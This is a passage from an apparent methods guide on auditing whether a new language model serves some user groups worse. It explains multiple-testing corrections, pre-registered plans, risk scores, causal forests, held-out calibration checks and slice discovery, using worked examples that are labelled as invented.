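where α is the significance level of each test. At the 5% level, this is 23% for 5 tests, 54% for 15 and 92% for 50. Tests on overlapping groups, such as older users and retired users, tend to go wrong together, which usually lowers the chance of any false finding. The average number of false findings is still α × k, however the tests are related.

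This arithmetic is easy to apply when an auditor knows how many tests they ran. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that a researcher who runs only one test can have the same problem if they would have run a different test on different data. They contrast this with "fishing", in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best. They think most researchers don't fish, but start from a general idea, look at the data and choose a test that seems natural, without noticing that another test would have seemed just as natural if the data had shown a different pattern.

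An auditor might start with the general idea that the new model serves second-language users worse. The auditor looks at average ratings and task completion, sees a wider gap in ratings, decides that ratings are the more sensitive measure, and tests only that gap. If neither gap is real and the two outcomes are independent, this test will be significant 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time, almost twice its 5% level.

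Auditors usually have many more choices than that. Suppose an auditor has data on 8 traits and could divide users by each trait in 3 ways (for example, splitting age at 40, at 55 or into bands). There are also 4 outcomes to test and 2 reasonable rules for excluding people, such as dropping or keeping those who sent only one message. That makes 8 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 192 analyses. If no group differed, about 10 would look significant on average.

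Those 10 would not be spread evenly across the traits. Each trait accounts for 24 of the analyses, which largely reuse the same data, so a chance pattern in one trait could make a dozen of them significant together. An auditor who found the same gap with several cut-offs and outcomes might mistake that agreement for confirmation. If the 8 traits are independent, the chance that at least one analysis is significant is between 34% and nearly 100%, depending on how closely the analyses of each trait agree.

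Gelman and Loken illustrate the problem with two psychology studies from 2013 on how the menstrual cycle affects behaviour. One compared days 6 to 14 of the cycle with all other days, and the other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Both reported significant results. The first study's researchers replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, that fertile women are more likely to wear red or pink. Gelman and Loken accept this but point out that a result for red alone or pink alone would also have supported the hypothesis.

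The criticism is hard to prove against any particular study because it concerns analyses that nobody ran. A researcher might also answer that papers should report what is in the data, expected or not. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this, but observe that the p value then loses its meaning, because its calculation assumes the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

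The pancreas trial shows how hard it is to count afterwards the comparisons that researchers could have made. Fingerhut and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their subgroup after the trial, and they divided the 5% significance level by 2 because they had two candidate subgroups. But these two remained after the researchers looked at more than ten characteristics of the patients and operations, so 2 is probably too low. The interaction's p value of 0.034 also misses the resulting threshold of 0.025, although the separate tests within the two subgroups (0.014 and 0.015) and a second measure of the interaction (0.020) meet it. The researchers call for a new trial of patients sewn by hand.

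### Writing the plan first

The simplest remedy is to publish a dated plan before seeing any outcomes. For each comparison, the plan should specify the trait, cut-off, outcome, exclusions, scale (points or ratios) and test. This reduces the 192 analyses to the number in the plan. The drawback is inflexibility, because an auditor may discover too late that 55 was a poor age cut-off. They can still run the better analysis if they label it as exploratory.

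Medical journals already expect this labelling. CONSORT is a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should contain, and Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, describe its latest version. It asks researchers to:

- say where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan
- list important changes made after the trial began, including any unplanned outcomes or analyses, with reasons
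- mark every subgroup analysis as planned or not, in both the methods and the results
- discuss the number of analyses among the trial's limitations, where relevant

Researchers who made no correction for multiple tests should say so, especially if they ran many. CONSORT does not prescribe a correction or limit the number of subgroups. A trial can comply in full and still report a false finding, but readers can see how many tests could have produced one.

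Guidelines for trials also recommend testing few subgroups, and only those with earlier evidence or a strong rationale, as Selby and colleagues note. Auditors have some evidence to use. For example, reward models judge answers in African American English less accurately, so an auditor could reasonably predict that its speakers gain less from preference training. Predicting the direction allows a one-sided test, which needs about a fifth fewer users for the same power. However, the auditor then cannot claim a significant result if the difference runs the other way. A short list also leaves out any group whose problems nobody has foreseen.

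The auditor can also state in the plan how large a gap must be to matter. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance, instead of whether it differs from zero. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the auditor measures a gap of 9 points with a standard error of 2. A one-sided 95% lower bound is 9 − 1.645 × 2 = 5.7 points, so the model violates the tolerance. With a standard error of 3, the bound is 4.1 points. The gap is then probably real, but the audit has not shown that it exceeds the tolerance.

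Tang and colleagues recommend this strict test for formal accusations, where a false accusation is harmful. For early screening, they offer more sensitive tests, which miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms about gaps close to the tolerance. The auditor should choose between the two before seeing the data, since the choice can change the verdict.

### Correcting for several planned tests

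Even a short plan usually contains more than one test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of any false finding at or below 5%. The Holm correction gives the same guarantee and detects every difference that Bonferroni detects, and sometimes more. It compares the smallest of k p values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p value that exceeds its threshold.

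The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives a weaker guarantee by controlling the false discovery rate, the average share of reported findings that are false. It ranks the p values from smallest to largest and finds the last one at or below 0.05 × rank/k. That result and all those ranked before it count as findings.

Suppose an auditor tests five groups and gets the p values below.

| Group | p value | Uncorrected threshold | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
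|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language users | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Over-65s | 0.011 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Users without a degree | 0.018 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| Rural users | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Specialists | 0.200 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Number of findings | | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Holm's method can replace the Bonferroni correction for deciding which groups differ, though Bonferroni is easier to turn into confidence intervals. Both reduce power. With 15 tests, Bonferroni lowers the significance threshold to 0.33%, and a study planned for 80% power without a correction would have about 45%. Restoring 80% power takes 82% more users. Small groups already have few users, so the best way to limit the loss of power is to test fewer groups.

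Controlling the false discovery rate preserves more statistical power than controlling the chance of any false positive. It suits an audit that gives a developer a list of groups to investigate, because one false alarm among 20 groups does little harm. But it limits the share of false alarms in the list on average, not the chance that any particular group is one, so an auditor who accuses a developer of failing one named group needs a stricter standard.

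Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, audited COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Using data on 6,781 people, they tested every combination of race, sex and age group. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with a false discovery rate of 10%, to flag groups whose members were wrongly rated as high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average. Earlier work had concentrated on the higher error rate for Black defendants. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, which suggests that the program was also failing young people in general, a problem that an audit limited to race would have missed.

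### Bounds for every group at once

An auditor may want to say how well a model serves each group, and not only which groups it fails. Ordinary 95% intervals are unsuitable for this if there are many groups, because some of them will probably be wrong, and the most striking results are the likeliest to be among them. Cherian and Candès calculate bounds that are all correct together with 95% probability. In simplified form, the method works like this:

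1. Draw a new sample of users at random from the audit's own data, the same size as the original, allowing repeats.
2. For each group, measure how far its estimate has moved from the original, in standard errors.
3. Record the largest movement in any group.
4. Repeat many times, and let c be the value that the largest movement exceeds in 5% of the repetitions.

Each group's interval is then its estimate plus or minus c standard errors. For 15 separate groups, c is about 2.93, only slightly below the 2.94 that Bonferroni would require. The reduction is larger when groups overlap, because their estimates are then correlated and the largest deviation among them tends to be smaller.

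Since the bounds hold for all the groups at once, the auditor can look at the results, pick the worst group and quote its bound without further correction, as long as the method covered that group. The bounds don't correct for choosing the outcome or exclusion rule after seeing the results. If the upper bound on the failure rate is below 20% for every group, the auditor can also say with 95% confidence that no group has a failure rate above 20%.

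Small groups get the widest margins. Their standard errors are unreliable, so Cherian and Candès set a minimum share of the data, 1% in their examples, below which the margin widens faster as groups shrink. Halving the size of a group below that share makes its margin four times as wide, compared with 1.4 times for a larger group. In one demonstration, they used 4,000 data points to test a prediction method that was right 90% of the time overall. Across 1,275 overlapping ranges of the data, they could guarantee only that the method was right at least 80.2% of the time in any range covering a fifth of the scale.

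The guarantee is also approximate in small samples. In one set of simulations, bounds meant to all be correct at once in 90% of runs achieved this in only 81% to 85% of runs with 100 to 400 data points, and in about 88% with 800 or more. An auditor with a few hundred users can expect the bounds to be somewhat too narrow.

### Reporting every reasonable analysis

If there was no plan, or the plan left choices open, the auditor can run all 192 analyses and publish the results together. Readers can then see whether a gap for second-language users appears with every outcome and exclusion rule or only with one combination. The proportion of significant results isn't a p value, though, because the analyses share data.

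To estimate how many significant results chance would produce, the auditor can randomly reassign whole trait profiles among users and rerun every analysis. Suppose 30 of the real analyses were significant. If 200 of 1,000 shuffled datasets also gave at least 30 significant results, the real count would be unremarkable. If only 5 of them did, the count would be hard to attribute to chance.

Publishing every reasonable analysis still leaves room for the auditor's discretion, because someone has to decide which analyses are reasonable. Including many that use a noisy outcome would hide a real gap among null results. Publishing them all works best alongside a plan that names one main analysis, so that the others show how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

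### One score in place of many traits

When researchers test one trait at a time, the results don't show what to expect for someone who is old, rural and a second-language speaker, and no correction can fix this. *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) recommends an alternative for medical trials called risk modelling. Researchers combine many traits into a single score, the predicted risk of a bad outcome, and compare the treatment's effect among patients with low and high scores.

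Risk matters because the same relative reduction prevents far fewer bad outcomes among people at low risk, as in the earlier blood pressure example. For them, a side effect can cancel the benefit. If a drug cuts the risk of death by a quarter but also kills 1 patient in 100, patients whose risk is 4% gain nothing.

The researchers first calculate a score, lp, by adding up a patient's traits, each weighted by how strongly it predicts the outcome. They then fit

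log-odds of outcome = α + β₁T + β₂lp + δ(lp × T)

where T is 1 for treated patients. A single test of whether δ is zero replaces a separate test for every trait. To present the results, researchers usually divide patients into four equal groups by score and report the effect in each, in both absolute and relative terms.

Kent and colleagues give the example of RITA-3, a trial of early invasive treatment in 1,810 patients with unstable heart disease. Death or another heart attack was about eight times as common in the eighth of patients with the highest risk scores as in the quarter with the lowest. The treatment helped the high-risk patients considerably but did nothing for the half with the lowest scores. The average result described the treatment's effect well only for the quarter of patients just above that half.

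Grouping people by one score can reveal more than grouping them by many separate traits, because the score separates them more sharply. Huber, Beilstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses*, reanalysed a trial of a clot-dissolving drug in 3,010 stroke patients. Predicted outcomes covered much the same range for men and women and overlapped considerably between age groups, but they were far apart when patients were divided into quarters by score. The drug had no clear effect overall, changing the rate of good recovery by −1.5 percentage points (95% interval −4.9 to 1.9), but its effect varied strongly with the score (p = 0.0003). It seemed to help patients with poor prospects and possibly harmed those who were likely to recover anyway.

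The PATH Statement urges caution about subgroup results from trials with no overall effect, such as this one. Huber and colleagues answer that doctors had good reason to expect the drug's effect to vary, because the patients differed widely and the drug was known to carry risks. They also ran one test of the score instead of a dozen tests of separate traits, which makes a chance result at p = 0.0003 unlikely. *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects* (Rekkas, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) summarizes simulations in which trials too small to detect interactions with single traits could often detect an interaction with risk, even when the score predicted outcomes only moderately well.

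### Predicted dissatisfaction as a score for users

For an audit, the equivalent of a patient's risk is the probability that the comparison model will fail the user. The auditor could estimate it from conversations from before the trial, using traits such as first language, age, schooling and expertise, and then keep the formula unchanged. Suppose 20,000 new users get the old or the new model at random, and the auditor divides them into quarters by this estimate. The numbers below are invented.

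| Predicted failure with the old model | Old model fails | New model fails | Gain from switching | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10% | 6% | 4 points | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| Second quarter | 20% | 14% | 6 points | 3.9 to 8.1 |
| Third quarter | 30% | 24% | 6 points | 3.5 to 8.5 |
| Highest quarter | 50% | 52% | −2 points | −4.8 to 0.8 |

The new model is better by 3.5 points on average, but the users whom the old model served worst show no gain. The highest quarter's gain is 7.3 points below the average of the other three, with a standard error of 1.5, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor can't say that the new model made things worse for this quarter, because the interval for its gain includes zero.

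Kent and colleagues warn against building the score from only the trial users who got the old model, even though those users show how often it fails. Some of them will have had bad luck, and the formula will partly fit that luck as if it were a feature of people like them. The old model's failures will then look too common in the highest quarter and too rare in the lowest. The new model's results won't be distorted this way, because its users weren't included in the fitting. The new model will therefore seem to help the worst-served users more than it does, which could hide the pattern in the table.

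Fitting the scoring formula to earlier data avoids the problem. If no earlier data exist, the auditor can fit it to everyone in the trial without using the model each person was given as an input. Rekkas and colleagues describe two other remedies. The auditor can score each person with a formula fitted to everyone else, or repeatedly split the sample, fitting the formula on one part and estimating the effects on the other.

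The score can miss groups that a change of model affects in opposite ways, and this matters more for preferences than for medicine. In the example of short and long answers, predicted dissatisfaction with a model that chose a length at random would be 50% for everyone, so the score could not separate the majority from the minority. Yet switching to a model that always answered briefly would raise the majority's success rate by 40 points and lower the minority's by 40. To detect that harm, an auditor would have to test the right trait by name or search the data for people whom the switch affected differently.

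## Searching for groups nobody named

A plan protects an auditor from chance findings, but it covers only the groups someone thought of. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, point out that rules that stop researchers from searching for extreme subgroups also make strong but unexpected differences hard to discover. They propose the causal forest, which searches many traits at once by a fixed procedure and estimates how much each kind of person gains from a treatment. An auditor can use it to look for users who gain little from a new language model or are worse off with it.

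### What goes in, and what the forest subtracts

Suppose a developer randomly assigns users to an old or a new model. For each user, the forest takes as input the traits x recorded before the trial, the assigned model M (1 for new, 0 for old) and the outcome Y. If the old model is the checkpoint from just before preference training, the forest searches for the users who benefited least from that training.

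Ordinary prediction methods learn from examples of the right answer. Here the right answer would be each user's gain from switching, which nobody can observe because each user has only one of the two models. The forest has to compare different users instead, and they differ in ways that have nothing to do with the models. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, therefore begin by subtracting what the traits already predict:

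Ỹ = Y − ŷ(x) and M̃ = M − e(x)

Here ŷ(x) is the outcome predicted from the user's traits, ignoring which model they had, and e(x) is the probability that such a user gets the new model. Two preliminary forests estimate these quantities without using that user's data. In a trial that assigns half of users to each model, e(x) is 0.5, so M̃ is 0.5 for users of the new model and −0.5 for the others. Subtracting ŷ(x) then mainly reduces noise. If the traits explain a fifth of the variance in ratings, the standard deviation falls from 25 points to about 22.

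The subtraction matters more in usage logs, where people choose their model. *Splitting the Difference* (Ihlo and Behr, 2026) gives an example of six people whom a treatment does not affect. Three have an outcome of 0.5 and three an outcome of 1.5. Two of the high scorers but only one of the low scorers took the treatment, so the treated people average a third of a point more than the untreated. The original causal forest would divide these people by an irrelevant trait, because one branch then shows an apparent effect of 0.5 and the other shows none. Subtracting the right predictions (0.5 or 1.5) leaves zero for all six, which removes the false effect.

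In a simulation with 800 people, 10 traits and self-selection of this kind, Athey and colleagues found that the subtraction cut the forest's squared error by about half. In a simulation with random assignment, it made almost no difference, but the traits there predicted outcomes only through the treatment's effect, so there was little to subtract.

### One split by hand

A tree divides users into two branches by a single trait, then divides each branch again, and so on. At each step it looks for the split with the largest value of

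Δ = (n_L × n_R / n²) × (τ̂_L − τ̂_R)²

where n_L and n_R are the numbers of users in the left and right branches, n is their total, and τ̂_L and τ̂_R are the estimated effects of the new model in each branch. The software computes a faster approximation of this quantity. The example below has eight invented users, whose ratings are out of 100.

| User | First language | Age | Model | Rating | Predicted rating | Difference (Ỹ) |
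|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | Under 50 | Old | 70 | 74 | −4 |
| 2 | English | Under 50 | New | 80 | 74 | 6 |
| 3 | English | Over 50 | Old | 66 | 70 | −4 |
| 4 | English | Over 50 | New | 74 | 70 | 4 |
| 5 | Other | Under 50 | Old | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | Other | Under 50 | New | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 7 | Other | Over 50 | Old | 58 | 56 | 2 |
| 8 | Other | Over 50 | New | 52 | 56 | −4 |

Among native English speakers, Ỹ averages 5 with the new model and −4 with the old one, so the estimated effect is 9 points. Among the other users, the averages are −2 and 2, so the estimated effect is −4 points. The two effects differ by 13 points, so Δ = (4 × 4 / 64) × 13² = 42.25. Splitting by age gives effects of 4 points for younger users and 1 point for older ones, so Δ = 0.25 × 3² = 2.25. The tree splits on language because that split has the larger Δ.

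The factor n_L × n_R / n² favours even splits. It is 0.25 for two equal branches and 0.0099 when one branch holds 1% of users, so the difference in effect between the branches must be about five times as large in the second case to score as highly. This keeps the tree from splitting on a few odd ratings, but it also makes small groups harder to find.

### Separate data for finding and measuring

Suppose 1,000 users have 20 yes-or-no traits, each of which divides them in half, and none of the traits is related to the new model's effect. With σ = 25, the largest difference in effect between the two halves of any split will typically be nearly 7 points by chance. If a tree uses the same users to choose the split and measure the difference, those 7 points will look like a real finding.

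Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, avoid this by using one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effects in the resulting groups, an approach they call honesty. They tested it on single causal trees with simulated data. When trees used the same data for both steps, 90% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 80% to 85% of the time, compared with 89% to 90% for honest trees. However, trees that used all 1,000 observations for both steps had a squared error 7% to 24% lower than honest trees that used 500 for each.

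A forest can recover part of that loss. In Wager and Athey's version, each tree draws a random subsample of users and uses one half to place splits and the other to estimate effects. Because each tree draws and divides its own subsample, every user eventually serves both purposes, but never in the same tree.

In *Honesty in Causal Forests*, Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025) question whether honesty should remain the default in widely used software. They compared honest forests with forests that reuse their data on 7,500 benchmark datasets, each combining real traits of 4,802 people with simulated outcomes. Neither forest passed a test for varying effects in 496 of the datasets. In the other 7,004, reusing the data gave more accurate individual estimates about three quarters of the time. Honest forests needed up to 27% more data to match the others where effects varied most relative to the noise,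 but about 7% less where the signal was weakest.

Honesty leaves each tree with fewer users for choosing splits, so the tree misses more real differences, but it also keeps noise that influenced the splits from biasing the effect estimates. Hou and Fernández-Loría recommend reusing the data when the aim is to predict each person's effect, and honesty when the aim is to test hypotheses or build confidence intervals. An audit usually has the second aim. Its signal is also likely to be weak, since effects that vary by two or three points are small compared with ratings that vary by 25.

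They also note that a user who helps to estimate effects in one tree may have helped to choose the splits in another, so the forest as a whole is not fully honest. An auditor who wants to verify a group still needs users whose data was not used in any tree.

### From many trees to one estimate

A single tree can change a lot when a few users change, so the forest grows hundreds or thousands of them. Wager and Athey averaged the trees' estimates. Athey and colleagues instead use the trees to decide which users resemble each other. To estimate the effect for someone with traits x, each tree gives equal weight to the users in the same final branch (or leaf) as x and no weight to anyone else. Averaging these weights over the trees gives αᵢ(x), the weight of user i. For example, if user i shares a leaf with x in three trees out of four, and those leaves hold 10, 20 and 20 users, then αᵢ(x) is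 (1/10 + 1/20 + 1/20 + 0)/4 = 0.05. The estimate is

τ̂(x) = Σ αᵢ(x) M̃ᵢ Ỹᵢ / Σ αᵢ(x) M̃ᵢ²

where both sums run over all users. With equal weights on the four native English speakers in the table, the top is 9 and the bottom is 1, which gives the same 9 points as before.

Other methods that average over similar people need someone to define similarity in advance, but the forest learns it from the splits. If age hardly changes the new model's effect, few trees will split on age, so a 25-year-old can count as similar to a 70-year-old.

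When people contribute several conversations each, the forest should sample people rather than individual conversations. Otherwise, it may predict the effect for one of a person's conversations from that same person's other ratings. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* (Athey and Wager, 2019) describes this adjustment for students who share a school.

### Checking the forest on held-out users

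Every forest predicts different effects for different users, even when the switch affects everyone equally. Athey and Wager analysed data on 10,391 students in 76 schools, simulated from a real study of a short intervention meant to convince students that intelligence can grow. The intervention helped on average, and the forest's predictions varied between students. But neither of two tests found a significant link between the predicted differences and real ones, so the forest had not identified any students who clearly gained more or less than the rest.

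Suppose an auditor trains a forest on half of a trial and holds out 10,000 users as a confirmation sample. The forest predicts the new model's effect on each of those users from their traits. The auditor sorts the users into groups by predicted effect, then measures the actual effect in each group by comparing members who had the new model with those who had the old one. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) defines these sorted-group effects without assuming that the measured effects rise from one group to the next as the predictions do. The numbers below are invented, with σ = 25.

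| Users, sorted by prediction | Number | Predicted effect | Measured effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 1,000 | −6.0 | −1.5 | −4.6 to 1.6 |
| Next four tenths | 4,000 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Upper half | 5,000 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 2.6 to 5.4 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 to 4.0 |

The forest estimates that a tenth of users lose 6 points under the new model, but the loss among held-out users is a quarter of that size and could easily be zero. An auditor who published the forest's figure would therefore exaggerate the loss, even with honest trees. Picking the lowest tenth of thousands of noisy predictions selects users whose estimates chance has pushed down. Reporting only significant results exaggerates effects in the same way.

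Still, the forest's lowest tenth gained about 5 points less than everyone else, with an interval from 1.7 to 8.3, so these users probably do benefit less from the new model. It is unclear whether the new model harms them. If the true effect is −1.5 points, an auditor would need about 8,700 such users for an 80% chance of showing that it is below zero.

A calibration test measures how far to trust the predicted differences. Athey and Wager fit the equation

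Ỹ = a × τ̄M̃ + b × (τ̂(x) − τ̄)M̃ + error

where τ̄ is the average prediction. If b is 1, the predicted differences between users are the right size on average. If b is 0, they are worthless. In the example, a calculation from the three groups puts b at about 0.49, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.79, so the forest detects real differences but makes them look twice as large as they are. Athey and Wager ran the test on the forest's own training data, predicting each student's effect only from trees that had not used that student's school, and they warned that no theory yet justified the resulting p value. Using a confirmation sample avoids the problem.

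The rank-weighted average treatment effect ignores the size of the predictions and tests only their order. *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects* (2021) builds it from a curve, the targeting operator characteristic (TOC). For an audit that looks for harm, the users with the lowest predictions come first:

TOC(u) = average effect in the first share u of users − average effect among everyone

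In the example, TOC is −4.5 points for the first tenth, −1.0 for the first half and 0 for everyone, as it always is. If the ranking were worthless, the curve would stay near zero. The area under the curve, AUTOC, is a single number that the auditor can test against zero. Another version, the Qini coefficient, multiplies the points on the curve by u before adding them up.

The choice between the Qini coefficient and AUTOC affects how much small groups count. If the forest ranks everyone correctly, the Qini coefficient has a magnitude of 0.25 both when the effect on 5% of users is 10 points below average and when the effect on 50% of users is 1 point below average. AUTOC has a magnitude of 1.6 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (2026) likewise notes that AUTOC puts more emphasis on the people ranked first. AUTOC is therefore the better choice for an auditor who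 fears that a model fails a few users badly.

The result from any single split of users into training and held-out sets can depend on chance. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) repeats the whole process over many random splits, 100 in its study of immunisation incentives in India, and reports medians across them.

### Describing the users the forest finds

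A developer can't picture who is in "the lowest tenth by predicted effect." One remedy is to compare the traits of the sorted groups. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) describes this as a way to explore how people with large and small effects differ. For example, the auditor might find that 60% of the lowest tenth write in a second language, compared with 15% of other users.

A shallow tree turns the forest's predictions into a rule. The auditor fits a tree with two or three levels to those predictions and reads off the path to the leaf with the lowest prediction, such as "writes in a second language and is over 55". Athey and Imbens recommend small trees when people have to remember and apply the result.

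The rule defines a new group, so the auditor has to measure the effect again for that group. Suppose the rule fits 1,400 of the 10,000 held-out users, 700 from the lowest tenth and 700 from the next four tenths. If both sets are typical of the tenths they came from, the average effect under the rule is (−1.5 + 2.9)/2 = 0.7 points. The group the rule describes gains slightly, even though the group the forest found seemed to lose.

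Athey and Imbens argue that researchers can report the effects in an honest tree's leaves without worrying about multiple tests. This holds for the search that built the tree, but an auditor who publishes the worst of ten leaves has made a further selection. If all ten leaves had the same size and true effect, the lowest estimate would on average be about 1.5 standard errors too low. The simultaneous bounds in the previous section would correct for this.

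### How forests mislead

Most forest software also ranks traits by importance, roughly according to how often and how early the trees split on them. This ranking doesn't show which groups are underserved or by how much, though auditors can easily mistake it for a list of those groups. If age ranks first, the model may underserve old, young or middle-aged users, and the difference may be half a point or ten. A trait can also rank higher because it has more possible split points. Age has dozens, for example, while a yes-or-no question about first language has only one. Athey and Imbens explain that the more split points a tree tries, the more likely one is to look useful by chance.

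When traits are correlated, a search can mistake one for another. If most second-language users in a trial also use the assistant on a phone, some trees will split on language and others on the device, and a slightly different sample could reverse which trait ranks as more important. *From Tokens to Policy* (Cadei, Otchere and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an anti-poverty programme that works better near markets. Satellite images show roads more readily than markets, so road density may appear to explain the programme's success, even though building roads to places without markets would not improve its results.

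A larger trial does not solve this. Cadei and colleagues simulated experiments on photographs of faces in which only two features, a hat and glasses, changed the treatment's effect. They described each image by 9,216 computed features and tested them one at a time. As the sample grew, the tests flagged more and more features that were merely associated with hats or glasses. Their own method, which repeatedly adds the feature that explains most of the remaining variation, became more accurate with more data. An audit can use an associated feature to identify who is badly served, but a developer who wants to fix the cause needs to distinguish it from the features associated with it.

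Tree-based searches often miss small groups. Suppose that in a trial with 4,000 users, the new model lowers scores by 10 points for 2% of them, or 80 people. If each tree draws half of the users and uses half of those to place its splits, that leaves about 20 members of the group, ten with each model. The standard error of their effect is 11 points, so a 10-point loss is hard to distinguish from noise.

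A forest can also miss large groups because each tree is built one split at a time. Suppose the new model gains 5 points among younger native speakers and older second-language users, and loses 5 among older native speakers and younger second-language users, with all four groups equally large. Splitting users by age alone or by language alone shows no difference. Splitting by one and then the other would reveal the pattern, but because the first split shows no benefit, only some trees will make it, by chance.

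No search can find a group defined by something that nobody recorded. If the new model fails beginners and the trial did not record expertise, the forest can detect the problem only through traits that happen to go with being a beginner. To address this limit, Cadei and colleagues added satellite images to the household surveys from two African anti-poverty programmes. A chat audit can similarly use the user's first message, which is written before the model replies. Its topic, length and reading level can go into the forest as traits.

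### A forest at work: on-demand tutoring

None of the language-model audits described so far searched for groups with a causal forest. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (Vanacore, Groot and colleagues, 2026) examined a fairly similar situation, but with human tutors. Pupils on a mathematics platform could ask for help by text chat. The researchers compared 5,163 occasions when a pupil got help with 91,449 attempts at the same problems by pupils who never asked for help.

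Because pupils ask for help when they are stuck, a simple comparison would make tutoring look useless. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on other pupils' records to summarise what each pupil knew just before the moment in question, and gave this summary to an honest forest of 500 trees. They found that tutoring raised the chance of solving the next problem by 4.0 percentage points (interval 2.5 to 5.5). Pupils whose records predicted poorer performance gained more.

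As a check, the researchers estimated tutoring's "effect" on a problem that pupils had attempted before the session. The estimate should have been zero, but it was −1.7 points (interval −3.1 to −0.2), though this was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. The tutored pupils may therefore have been struggling more than the data could show, in which case the study underestimates the benefit of tutoring.

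The paper's claims about individual sessions are weaker. It reports estimated effects from −21 to +20 points and concludes that some sessions were counterproductive, but it includes no calibration test, sorted-group effects on held-out pupils or rank-weighted test. The estimates had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so the lowest is about seven standard deviations below the mean. A forest can easily produce a few such extremes where the data are sparse.

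Vanacore and colleagues also found that longer sessions had larger estimated effects. However, the forest's estimate for a session depends only on what the researchers knew before it began, so two pupils with identical records would get practically the same estimate even if one had an excellent tutor and the other a poor one. The finding therefore means that pupils who were predicted to benefit more also tended to have longer sessions, not that longer sessions work better. Likewise, an auditor cannot tell whether longer chatbot conversations help users more by comparing a forest's predictions for long and short conversations.

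### Auditing classifiers

A forest needs two models to compare, but an auditor can search for a service gap with just one by looking for the users that model fails most often. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) showed why checking one trait at a time is not enough. The example below uses invented failure rates for four groups of equal size.

| | Under 50 | Over 50 | Both ages |
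|---|---|---|---|
| First-language users | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Second-language users | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| All users | 20% | 20% | 20% |

This model would pass separate audits by age and by language, yet it fails half of its users three times as often as the other half.

With two traits, an auditor can check every combination. With 20 yes-or-no traits, each of which a group can require, exclude or ignore, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. Kearns and colleagues turn the search over to a classifier, a program trained to sort cases into two classes. It receives each user's traits and whether the model failed them, and picks out a set of users for which the following quantity is as large as possible:

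share of all users × difference between the set's failure rate and the overall rate

The users the search picks are the suspected group. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, no efficient method can always find the worst group. In practice, auditors use approximate searches, which can miss a group, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that no underserved group exists.

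Like the measure criticised earlier, this quantity gives little weight to small groups. An auditor who worries about rare but severe failures can instead set a minimum size, such as 200 users, and search for the widest gap among groups at least that large. Either way, the gap in the data the classifier searched will be larger than the true gap, so the auditor has to measure it again on other users.

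### Slice discovery in conversations

When an auditor has transcripts but few recorded traits, the text itself can suggest where to look. Slice discovery methods look for sets of similar cases, called slices, on which a model does unusually badly. For a chat assistant, a typical procedure has four steps:

1. Convert each user's opening message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
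2. Group messages that lie close together.
3. Rank the groups by how often the assistant failed.
4. Ask a person or a language model to describe what the worst groups have in common.

The result might be "requests to fill in benefit forms, in short sentences without articles", which nobody would have put in a plan.

Automated searches can miss groups that a model handles badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) tested search methods on 1,235 cases in which the poorly handled slice, or subset of the data, was already known. Its own method correctly identified the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The cases used images and medical recordings, so the rate for conversations could be higher or lower. The 36% figure measures how often the method finds a failure that exists, not how many of the slices reported in a real audit are false alarms.

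Chance alone can make many groups look underserved. Suppose an assistant fails 20% of all requests, whatever their topic, and an auditor sorts 5,000 conversations into 100 groups of 50. The worst group will typically have a failure rate of about 34%. A language model asked to describe those 50 conversations will nearly always find something they share, so a convincing description is no evidence that the assistant underserves that group.

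The auditor can test a slice by turning its description into a rule, applying the rule to conversations not used in the search, and counting failures among those that match. Whoever applies the rule should not see whether the assistant failed, or they may stretch the description to cover failed conversations. If the slice came from chance, its failure rate will fall back towards 20%. The auditor should also count by person, because 50 conversations about benefit forms may come from five people.

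A slice that survives is still a set of requests, not a group of users. To find out whether some people get worse answers to these requests than others, the auditor has to learn who sent them, for example by surveying a sample of the senders, and compare the answers they received.

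## Deciding whether a finding is credible

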